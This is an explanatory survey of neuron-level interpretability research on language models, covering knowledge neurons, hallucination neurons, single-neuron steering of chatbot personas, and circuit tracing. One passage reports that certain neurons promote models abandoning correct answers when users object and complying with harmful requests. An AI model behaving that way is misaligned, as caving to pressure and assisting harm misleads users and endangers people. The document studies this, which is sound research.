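Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For a control set chosen only for high activation, the changes were −1.47% and −1.27%. These changes are relative, so zeroing the neurons would lower a probability of 50% to about 35%, leaving most of it intact. Some drop was expected because the search had selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Doubling is a more independent test because it raises activations beyond the range the search covered.

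Dai and colleagues also collected new sentences from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer hidden. It was 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first half, and −0.018 on random sentences. This is good evidence that the neurons are selective.

They then tried to change facts by editing the neurons' write directions, subtracting the old answer's vector from each and adding eight times the new answer's vector. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%, compared with 4.7% and 0% when they edited random neurons.

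A second experiment erased whole kinds of fact by zeroing the write directions of 20 neurons. The measure was perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Erasing places of birth raised it by 106.6% for that kind of fact and by 1.1% for others. Erasing work locations raised it by 141.2% for that kind of fact and by 10.1% for others, so the side effects were not always small.

### Facts or habits of wording

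Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The search again returned a few neurons in BERT's upper layers. It found neuron L9N1094 for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and L10N2096 for most pairings with "this" or "that".

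Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which had not been used to find the neuron. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe singular nouns, though it mostly appears with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that they store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

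Their other objection is that the effect is small. Zeroing the neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. In an evaluation they cite, knowledge-neuron edits to facts succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of an MLP layer. After they used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

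Finding grammar neurons with this method doesn't show that the fact neurons are unrelated to facts, since a network could handle both in the same way, as Niu and colleagues suggest. The low rate of overturned answers is good evidence that the fact neurons aren't necessary, though self-repair could keep the rate low even if they contribute a good deal in normal use. The Rome example is harder to answer, because anyone who knows a country's capital can also name the country from the capital.

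Dai and colleagues presented their edits as a proof of concept. Later researchers have kept the idea but changed how they search for neurons and how they test them. When Chen and colleagues adapted the original method to Llama-2-7B as a baseline, suppressing the neurons it found for school subjects affected related and unrelated questions equally. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) scores neurons both on how far suppressing them weakens the target fact and on how well other knowledge survives. One earlier method did best at preserving other knowledge but poorly at weakening the target fact, which suggests that its neurons were not strongly tied to any particular fact.

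### Hallucination and language neurons

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations in six open models. They asked each model trivia questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, and used these shares to train a classifier, with an L1 penalty, to predict wrong answers. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, they are roughly 35 of the 348,160 neurons, or about 0.01%.

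On new trivia questions, classifiers using H-Neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The H-Neuron classifiers also mostly worked on biomedical questions and questions about invented things. The exception was the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 43.1% on invented things, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

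Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Lower factors generally made the models less likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon a correct answer when a user objected or comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons promote a general tendency to comply, with hallucination as one result. But the trend reversed at some points in some models, and they found simple suppression insufficient because a fix has to reduce hallucination without making the model less useful. They had set the L1 penalty partly by how well each model still answered trivia with its H-Neurons suppressed, so the search favoured neurons the model could do without.

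Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with stricter labels. Detection held up, but suppressing the neurons had little effect on the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and questions | Normal run | H-Neurons suppressed | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
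| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues describe both falls as statistically significant and beyond the random controls, but their significance test compares the suppressed run only with the normal run. On trivia, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the H-Neurons. On the biomedical questions, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the fall from suppressing the H-Neurons. The scoring also counted refusals as wrong answers, so the falls might partly come from the model refusing more often.

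The effect may be small partly because the H-Neurons have many near-duplicates. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues examined in Gemma, 19 correlated above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selected set. The L1 penalty hides such duplicates, as it did for the sentiment neuron. When the researchers refitted the classifier on resampled data, the selected sets overlapped only moderately. When they used a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, the selected neurons were mostly different. The H-Neurons help to detect hallucinations, but the model also carries that information elsewhere.

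Chen and colleagues' results look much stronger for languages than for school subjects. Suppressing the language neurons in Llama-2-7B changed the probability of the right answer 36 times as much on related questions as on unrelated ones, compared with a ratio of 1 for random neurons. For school subjects the ratio was 5.6, compared with 0.55 for random neurons. The 15 or so language neurons per question lay in many layers, whereas the neurons for school subjects clustered in the middle ones.

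A ratio of 36 shows that the effect is specific, but not how large it is. Changes of 36% on related questions and 1% on unrelated ones give this ratio, but so do changes of 0.36% and 0.01%. The French neuron in the largest Pythia model had a specific but small effect, since removing it affected French only slightly and almost nothing else.

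## Pushing a neuron up or down to change style

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution. In steering, the researcher changes the neuron's activation while the model runs and observes how the text changes. In 2017, Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at +1 to make the model write praise and at −1 to make it write complaints. In 2026, hobbyists and researchers steered neurons in chatbots that anyone can download. Most recent claims that one neuron makes a chatbot cold, sleepy or theatrical come from such experiments.

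If pushing a neuron changes the style, this shows only that the push is enough to cause the change at that strength and on those prompts. To judge this claim, we need to know how hard the researcher pushed and what an equally hard push on another neuron would have done.

### The size of a push

The usual procedure adds a constant Δ to one neuron's activation a at every token of the prompt and the reply. The neuron then adds (a + Δ)w to the residual stream instead of aw, where w is the neuron's output weight vector. This is the same as adding the fixed vector Δw at every position, as *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) points out. The model's weights don't change, so it returns to normal as soon as the addition stops.

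Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. A constant push overrides that switch and keeps the vector on everywhere, whether the model is writing a recipe or a love letter. They steered open models this way with neurons' write directions, choosing each neuron by what activates it and what it writes. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. It also needed no labelled examples or second network, because a neuron's write direction is already part of the model.

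The number Δ alone says little about how strong a push is. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), an attempt to control a model's investment bias with one neuron, defines the push as a raw shift in activation. The effect of such a shift depends on the length of the neuron's write direction and on the size of the stream it joins. Researchers therefore often give the dose d, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream:

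d = Δ‖w‖ / m, so Δ = d m / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the write direction, and m is the median length of the residual stream after that layer. A negative dose pushes the neuron down. The *Neuron Persona Library* uses this scaling, as do Chawla and Dhiman, who took it from neuron-explorer, a tool by the developer Lyra.

Suppose the stream has a median length of 60 and the write direction has a length of 0.9. A dose of 0.3 adds a vector of length 18, which requires raising the activation by 20. If the neuron stays between −2 and 2 on ordinary text, this push takes it to about ten times its normal maximum.

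The same dose can give pushes of different sizes in two experiments, because m depends on the passage used to measure it. The effective strength of a dose also varies within a single reply. Where the stream is half its median length, a dose of 0.3 acts like a dose of 0.6.

Published doses vary widely. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* mostly uses pushes of up to 0.12, and mentions an earlier study whose additions were nearly ten times as long as the stream. In the same paper, the largest dose that kept Qwen2.5-7B's multiplication accuracy within five points of normal was 0.01. That push used a direction computed from contrasting prompts, so the figure may not apply to a single neuron. But it suggests that accuracy on tasks with exact answers can fall at doses far below those that visibly garble the text.

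### From dose to angle

Normalisation removes the stream's overall length before each later layer reads it, so the effect of a push depends on how far it turns the stream. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, calculates this turn with a right triangle, writing g for the dose:

1. The stream has length m before the push, and the push adds a vector of length gm.
2. The two vectors are almost at right angles, so the new stream is the hypotenuse of a right triangle. Its length is √(m² + g²m²), or m√(1 + g²).
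3. The part of the new stream that lies along the write direction has length gm. Dividing this by the whole length gives the cosine of the angle θ between the new stream and the write direction.

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The stream started at 90° to the write direction, so it has turned by 90° − θ, and tan(90° − θ) = g.

| Dose g | cos θ | Turn of the stream | Increase in its length |
|---|---|---|---|
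| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.6° | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 16.7° | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 26.6° | 12% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 41% |
| 1.25 | 0.78 | 51.3° | 60% |

A dose of 0.3 therefore turns the stream by about 17 degrees and lengthens it by only 4%. Each further increase in the dose turns the stream less, and no dose can turn it by more than 90 degrees. Close to that limit, the stream points along the write direction whatever the text was, so later layers receive almost no other information.

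The right angle in the second step is approximately correct because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Liu measured cos θ in six model architectures at several doses, and the results matched the formula to two decimal places. Without a push, cos θ was about 0.00, except for a few neurons that started higher, at 0.24 and 0.36, because their normal activation was already large relative to the activation that would match the stream's length.

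### Between no effect and collapse

Liu's main claim is that pushing a neuron can control a behaviour only if the behaviour changes before the text collapses into repetition or scrambled text. A neuron's trigger is the value of cos θ at which the behaviour flips, and its ceiling is the value at which the text collapses. If the trigger is below the ceiling, values between the two change the behaviour while keeping the text coherent.

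Two of Liu's examples are easy to check automatically. Raising the activation of L25N347 in Qwen3-4B makes the model answer in Chinese instead of English, and a program can recognise Chinese characters. L19N13312 in Llama-3.1-8B switches addition to multiplication, so that 3 + 4 would give 12. Liu also measured coherence without a human or a language model as judge, using the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct for English, which drops when text repeats itself, and the variety of characters for Chinese.

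Switches like these flip at a cos θ of about 0.3, a turn of about 17 degrees. Models in the Qwen and Llama families collapse at doses of about 1.4 to 1.7, where cos θ is 0.81 to 0.86, which leaves a wide range of usable doses. Google's Gemma models collapse at a dose of about 0.31, about the dose at which the other families begin to switch. Liu attributes this to Gemma's residual stream being concentrated along very few directions. Gemma 2 and 3 also rescale the MLP layer's output before adding it to the stream, which limits how far one activation can move the stream, however high it is raised.

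Liu acknowledges that, as stated, the rule is close to a definition, because coherent control means the behaviour changes while the text stays coherent. The rule becomes a testable theory only if someone can predict the two thresholds before testing the neuron. Liu predicted the ceiling from the model's weights and one run on ordinary text, and estimated the trigger from the type of behaviour.

On 15 held-out neurons, the predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, on a scale where cos θ runs from 0 to 1. The forecast of whether a window existed was right for 11 of 15, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 10, so the test gives almost no evidence that the forecasts work. Liu had also decided in advance to count a neuron with no effect at any coherent dose as a kind of closed window rather than a failure of the theory, which makes the theory harder to refute.

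The geometry also affects how a neuron should be tested. A researcher who tries a single dose may call a neuron useless when the dose was too low, or destructive when it was too high. Pushing up and pushing down each need their own series of doses, because one direction may break the text without ever producing the behaviour. The replies also need to be long enough, since some changes appear only after the model has written for a while. The gradient can miss a neuron that switches a behaviour on, because a behaviour that needs a turn of 17 degrees may not respond to a tiny push.

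### The wave of autumn 2026

By late October 2026, hobbyists were publishing examples of single neurons with striking effects. The *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 neurons of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model. Its makers pushed each neuron up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. They credit steering experiments by someone called Sauers as their inspiration.

Normally Qwen3-8B replies that it is a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With L7N271 pushed up, it replied "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

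Each test began at a dose of 1.25, which turns the stream by 51 degrees. If the reply was incoherent, the makers tried 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, and kept the coherent reply from the highest dose. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, judged each reply for coherence and weirdness and named any persona, and no human checked its labels.

The sweep produced 1,891,603 replies, about a million of which were retries. Each test allowed at most three retries, so at least 38% of the pushes must have given an incoherent reply at a dose of 1.25. Liu reports that Qwen models collapse at higher doses, between 1.4 and 1.7. This is probably because Liu looks for repetition and scrambled text, while a language model can also mark fluent nonsense as incoherent.

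Many of the effects are fragile. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when only the other prompts in the batch were different. Batching changes tiny rounding errors, which probably decide the next token when two candidates are almost tied. Clear personas held up better, and 536 of 580 reappeared in reruns with three different batch layouts.

The sweep's most useful result may be that pushing a randomly chosen neuron this hard, up or down at random, produces a persona about 1 time in 26. Someone who tries a hundred neurons this way should expect about four personas, so finding a neuron that makes the model call itself a pirate is weak evidence that the neuron has anything to do with pirates.

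The question itself probably accounts for some of the personas. A reply to "Who are you?" tends to start with "I am", and the words promoted by the push then complete the sentence. A neuron that raises the scores of disease words could make Qwen say it is a virus without representing any character. The sweep used no other question, so it can't show whether a neuron represents a character or only promotes certain words. Keeping only the strongest coherent reply may also have hidden personas that appear only with weaker pushes.

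In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen put the same question to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Pushing single neurons produced answers that included an Egyptian sin-cleanser and a water-hen. Breen sampled some neurons, mostly in later layers, and warns that the samples don't show how common such replies are. A later search covered 5,984 more single-neuron pushes, as well as pairs of neurons. The AI agent Codex chose 42 discoveries from the results for being surprising, specific and readable, so they show possible effects of a push, not typical ones. Talkie also normally answers as a person of its time, so a reply that would count as a persona in Qwen3-8B may be ordinary for Talkie.

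Benson, in *These neurons control territorial claims*, pushed 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, one at a time, and mapped which country the model named as the owner of selected regions. Pushing these neurons changed the content of the model's answers rather than their style. Benson chose the displayed prompts to make each neuron's influence visible, so the map doesn't show how the neurons affect answers to geography questions in general.

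Neuronary, an online catalogue, collects recipes for steering a model with a single neuron, under names such as "Sleepy" and "Second Guesser". Watson then published two independent audits, *Persona neurons, pushed hard* on 25 October and *What steering demos measure* on 26 October, and Bowling published a third, *I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo*, also on 26 October. According to Chawla and Dhiman, the audits found that the effects vary with the dose, the evaluation and the quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory). They concluded that many published recipes are fragile or nonspecific.

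### Topic, manner or breakdown

Chawla and Dhiman tried four recipes from Neuronary before looking for a neuron of their own. They wanted a chat character who behaves like a "distant crush", guarded but sometimes warm. None of the four produced that style at the dose tested:

| Recipe | Neuron | Effect on the character's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | L21N9052 | Inserted words such as "partner" |
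| Sleepy | L19N4699 | Brought in sleep-related content |
| Second Guesser | L11N1807 | Repeated the prompt or dropped the character |
| Secret obsession | L19N5580 | Produced repetitive, incoherent text |

Pushing Partner and Sleepy had roughly the effects their names suggest, so this test isn't evidence against them as recipes. But they inserted a topic, and Chawla and Dhiman wanted a change of manner. The other two pushes broke the character or the text. The strength of the pushes may be partly to blame, because the catalogue and the test may have measured the length of the stream on different passages.

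Neurons that insert a topic are the least surprising, because if a neuron's write direction raises the scores of sleep words, a strong enough push will put sleep into any reply. Changing the manner is harder, because the reply should still answer the message with the same facts, but in a different tone. When the model breaks down, it loses track of the message, repeats itself or writes nonsense.

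Pushing a neuron can insert a topic or make the model break down, and either can look like a change of style. A character may seem cold only because the push promoted one word, such as "whatever". A damaged model tends to write vague replies that ignore what the user said, which a reader may take for emotional distance. Chawla and Dhiman list keyword insertion, general disengagement and lost coherence as effects that someone could mistake for distance.

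One way to tell these effects apart is to ask questions unrelated to the style. Suppose we push the smallpox neuron in Qwen3-8B again and ask for 9 times 6. If the model answers 54 but speaks as though it were the virus, that would suggest that the push creates a character. An answer about vaccination would suggest a topic, and a string of repeated words would suggest a breakdown. Pushing other neurons by the same amount shows how much of the change would follow from any push of that size.

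### L9N7515, the distant crush

Chawla and Dhiman's own search used the contrast method. They wrote eight messages, such as "Can we meet again soon?", and two replies to each. The guarded reply to this one suggests maybe next week, while the eager one proposes tomorrow. They ran the replies through Qwen3.5-4B and converted each neuron's average difference between guarded and eager replies into the units of the dose:

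q = (‖w‖ / m) × (mean activation on guarded replies − mean activation on eager replies)

If a neuron has q = 0.02, the vector it adds is longer on guarded replies than on eager ones, by 2% of the stream's length. The sign of q shows whether to push the neuron up or down to make replies more distant, and the ranking uses only the absolute value of q.

The wording of the examples strongly affected which neurons the search found. Chawla and Dhiman first contrasted guarded replies with replies in the style of an AI assistant. The neurons they found this way either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. Chawla and Dhiman found L9N7515 only after they rewrote both sets of replies in the character's own voice.

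In the first screening, a dose of +0.6 gave cold refusals every time, −0.6 gave effusive warmth, and pushing a random neuron changed little. At +0.3, the character turned invitations down but suggested an alternative, which was the intended style. Adding L13N4810, a neuron for affection from the catalogue, made the character cute instead of guarded at every dose tested.

The later tests used new messages and a short prompt that named the character Sam and set the reply length but did not describe a personality. Three language models from different companies rated the replies, with no information about which neuron, if any, had been pushed. Each model scored how distant the replies were, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (keeping the other person at arm's length).

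The raters generally found the replies more distant as the dose rose to about 0.4. At 0.5, distance stopped rising and coherence fell, so the replies became vaguer instead of colder, although 0.6 had still looked coherent in the unblinded screening. These results do not fit Liu's account of a switch very well, because distance grew gradually and the quality of the text suffered long before it collapsed. When the aim is to change manner, choosing a dose means balancing a stronger effect against worse replies.

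The final test used nine messages, each with three random seeds, which gave 27 replies per condition. The controls were three random neurons from the same layer at the same dose. The table gives average distance scores:

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons, +0.3 | 1.50 to 1.83 | 1.29 to 2.00 | 1.17 to 1.71 |
| L9N7515, +0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
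| L9N7515, +0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

All three raters scored L9N7515 well above every control. But the random neurons also made Sam more distant. The strongest of them produced 38% to 48% of the rise from L9N7515 at the same dose, depending on the rater, so part of the effect seems to come simply from disturbing the model.

The comparison also used only three control neurons. If L9N7515 were an ordinary neuron, it would still rank first among the four a quarter of the time by chance, though probably not by such a margin. Chawla and Dhiman had chosen the neuron and the doses in earlier exploratory rounds, and they present their averages as descriptive results, not as estimates for the model in general.

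Raters B and C gave the same distance score to 256 of 324 replies, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three raters judged the same text and may share biases. In a blind comparison, a human reviewer judged many pairs of replies to be about equally distant. When the reviewer noticed a difference, the reply from the L9N7515 run was the more distant one. Two colleagues reportedly agreed, but their individual answers are not available.

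Chawla and Dhiman then changed the direction of the push between messages to make Sam alternate between warm and cold. Each planned switch moved the dose between +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Over 24 switches, the three raters judged that pushing L9N7515 moved the replies in the planned direction 21, 19 and 18 times, and in the opposite direction once or twice. Pushing a random neuron on the same schedule moved them in the planned direction 7, 9 and 8 times and in the opposite direction 12, 8 and 7 times. This is stronger evidence than the single-message results, because general damage to the model would not reverse when the sign of the push does.

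Pushing the neuron toward cold changed Sam's replies more than pushing it toward warmth. Replies under a warm push scored 1.55, 1.45 and 1.39 for distance, close to the 1.56, 1.65 and 1.52 of an unpushed Sam. Sam was already eager, so the scale left little room to show more warmth. In these conversations, pushing the neuron mainly made an enthusiastic character colder and then let it return to normal.

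### What the push costs

The cold replies were less useful. One of the nine messages asked for 9 times 6. Sam answered correctly in all three trials without a push, and in eight of nine with random neurons pushed. With L9N7515 pushed to +0.3, only one of Sam's three replies contained the answer, and at +0.4 two did. The other replies dodged the question, in some trials with "Who cares about math". Sam never gave a wrong number, so the push seems to have made the character unwilling to answer rather than unable to calculate, which fits the role of a distant crush. The dodges presumably also raised the distance scores, since the averages include the arithmetic question.

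Coherence ratings fell from about 4.9 out of 5 without a push to between 4.2 and 4.6 with one. On six ordinary assistant tasks with no character to play, the push lowered warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06 at +0.3 and to 2.78 at +0.5. Task completion ratings fell from 4.06 to 3.97 and 3.89, respectively. Even with Sam's prompt, some replies stayed enthusiastic, such as one to news of a new job that began "OMG that's insane".

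Pushing the neuron changes how likely a guarded reply is, and the prompt determines how much that likelihood can change. Because the effect is strong in one role and weak outside it, a label like "the coldness neuron" doesn't fit. Chawla and Dhiman call the neuron a context-dependent steering coordinate.

The experiments covered one model, one character and short conversations. They did not compare the push with simpler ways of getting the same style, such as a sentence in the prompt telling Sam to act distant, or a direction built from many neurons. They also didn't test switching L9N7515 off while Sam was being distant for ordinary reasons, such as an insult from the user. Without that test, we know that pushing the neuron can make Sam colder, but not whether Qwen3.5-4B uses it to write cold replies when nobody is pushing.

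## Tracing the neurons that work together

When Chawla and Dhiman changed the activation of neuron L9N7515, a chat character became colder, but that neuron can't produce a cold reply by itself. Earlier neurons and attention heads determine its activation, and later ones turn the vector it adds into words. A full account of a behaviour therefore has to describe the whole circuit.

Researchers can look for the neurons that work with a given neuron by examining the weights between them. They can also attribute one output to units earlier in the network, then keep the smallest set of units that preserves the behaviour.

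### How InceptionV1 builds a car

Olah and colleagues examined the weights of a car detector in a mid-to-late layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron in this network has a separate weight for each earlier neuron at each place in a patch of the image, and it applies the same weights to every patch. The weights show what the neuron responds to and where in the patch. The car detector responds to car windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

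A simplified version, with invented weights, shows why neither part is enough:

car = ReLU(2 × windows at top − windows at bottom + 2 × wheels at bottom − wheels at top − 3)

Suppose each part counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A car gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the car detector fires. A bicycle gives 2 − 3 = −1, as does a house with windows at the top, and ReLU turns both into zero. An upside-down car gives −5. Switching off the wheel detector would stop the car detector from firing, but the wheel detector still isn't a car neuron, because it also fires on bicycles.

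Neurons that work together can also inhibit each other. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so anyone following the circuit forward would reach neurons that look unrelated to cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between those meanings.

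Reading weights is even harder in a language model. To see how one neuron directly affects a later one, we can multiply the first neuron's write direction by the second's reading and gate vectors. But attention may move the information to another position on the way. There are also many pairs to consider, since Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons and therefore about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Most of these connections do nothing on any given text, so researchers usually start from one output and work backwards.

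### Faithfulness and completeness

A list of neurons with high attribution scores is only a candidate circuit. Arora and colleagues test candidates on verbs that must agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the size of that preference is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". They measure this gap, m, in four runs:

- with the whole model;
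- with the circuit only, holding all other neurons at their averages;
- with everything except the circuit, whose neurons stay at their averages;
- with all the neurons at their averages.

Two ratios then describe the circuit:

faithfulness = (m with circuit only − m with none) / (m with whole model − m with none)

completeness = (m without circuit − m with none) / (m with whole model − m with none)

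If the gaps in the four runs are 6, 5.5, 1.5 and 1, faithfulness is 4.5/5 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.5/5 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, completeness should be low, because a low value means little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

Faithfulness and completeness are both needed because networks contain duplicate neurons. Suppose neurons P and Q each signal that the subject is plural, and either is enough to produce the full preference for "are". A circuit containing only P has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But with P removed, Q still produces the full preference, so completeness is 1, the worst possible value. A circuit containing both neurons has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

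### A hundred neurons for subject and verb

Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four types of sentences, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" rather than "has". For each type, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences, with a singular subject in one sentence and a plural subject in the other, and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs.

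They first ranked units with integrated gradients, using ten steps between the two sentences in each pair. With this method, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

They then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. For each text, RelP replaces the network's curved steps with straight-line ones that give the same result. It treats the attention weights, the normalisation divisor and the factor by which Swish scales its input as fixed numbers. For Swish, it therefore uses the slope of the line from zero to the current point instead of the slope at that point, which helps when estimating what would happen if the activation fell to zero.

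One product remains, because a gated neuron multiplies its gate reading by its other reading. If the readings are 3 and 4, their product is 12. Multiplying each reading by its gradient credits each with 12, or 24 in total, which is twice the product. RelP halves the gradient, so each reading gets 6.

With RelP, neurons did as well as the autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues report that about 100 neurons are enough to control the choice of verb, and that about 200 give nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They count the same neuron at two positions in the text as two neurons. Using neurons also avoids a practical problem with sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the model's activations only approximately and leave out a part that has no interpretation.

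In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. L17N4140, for example, fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons are in the last layers and relate to the verb's form. One of them, L29N10537, fires before forms of "be" in several languages.

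The circuit is small only if its connections aren't counted. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The test also uses sentences that follow fixed templates and compares only two verb forms, so it doesn't show what else these neurons do.

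### The "say a capital" neuron

Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step task: naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin. An earlier study of a different model had found features for these steps using cross-layer transcoders, separate networks that stand in for the MLP layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

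They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, except 12 they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question this left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The researchers then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but not Texas's. This is good evidence that the model handles the state and the request for a capital separately. However, the diagram is tidy partly because the researchers chose its 23 neurons by their descriptions and left out the other 234.

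The most important neuron in the "say a capital" group is L23N8079, which acts through its negative pole. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this kind. On most of them, changing this one neuron was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This presumably happened at factors below 1, since the neuron promotes capitals.

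L23N8079 therefore strongly influences whether the model takes the last step from state to capital. It doesn't determine which state Dallas is in, because the model still gets to Texas when this neuron is altered. It also doesn't seem to select Austin from among the capitals, which the "Texas" and "say Austin" neurons appear to do. In a minority of the questions, altering L23N8079 didn't change the answer.

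Multiplying an activation is also a milder test than adding a constant to it, as most steering experiments do, because doubling the activation of a silent neuron leaves it silent. The experiment therefore shows what L23N8079 does where it already fires, but not whether activating it elsewhere would make the model start naming capitals.

### Neurons that vote

A circuit can depend on a group of neurons without depending on any one of them. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups without choosing a behaviour in advance. They ran 10 million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, noted the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores, and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used an algorithm to divide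 this network of links into groups, which they call communities.

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". The "an" neuron in GPT-2 does the reverse, promoting the article before the noun. Without the six neurons, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential".

Shilov and colleagues measured how much removing neurons changed the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Keeping the six and removing nearly all the other 86,016 neurons in their layers gave only 0.053. They also kept four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts. The other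 26 layers ran normally, so the six neurons are sufficient only within their own layers.

They then tried all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers still removed:

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14N11888 only | 0.68 |
| All except L14N11888 and L5N3846 | 0.65 |
| All except L14N11888, L5N3846 and L12N14182 | 2.20 |
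| None | 4.56 |

L14N11888 alone produces most of the group's effect, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. A researcher who ablated only this neuron would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. Shilov and colleagues describe the group's behaviour as redundant voting, because the neurons push in the same direction and a few of them are enough.

Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing only neuron L23N6134 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore have to test each case to find out how many partners can replace a neuron.

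Groups like these account for a modest part of what the model does. Using communities of at most 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They examined only the last position of each prompt, so their method misses circuits that span several positions.

### Different examples, different neurons

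A circuit may also change from one example of a task to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced 1,000 examples for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each example, they kept the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores as its circuit. A median of about 4% of a circuit's neurons appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers instead, the median was 78% or 89%, depending on the attribution method.

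Although few neurons were shared, ablating a task's own shared neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's. For circuits made of heads and layers, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 points, because different tasks used mostly the same ones. Neuron circuits were therefore more specific to a task than circuits of heads and layers, but less consistent. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

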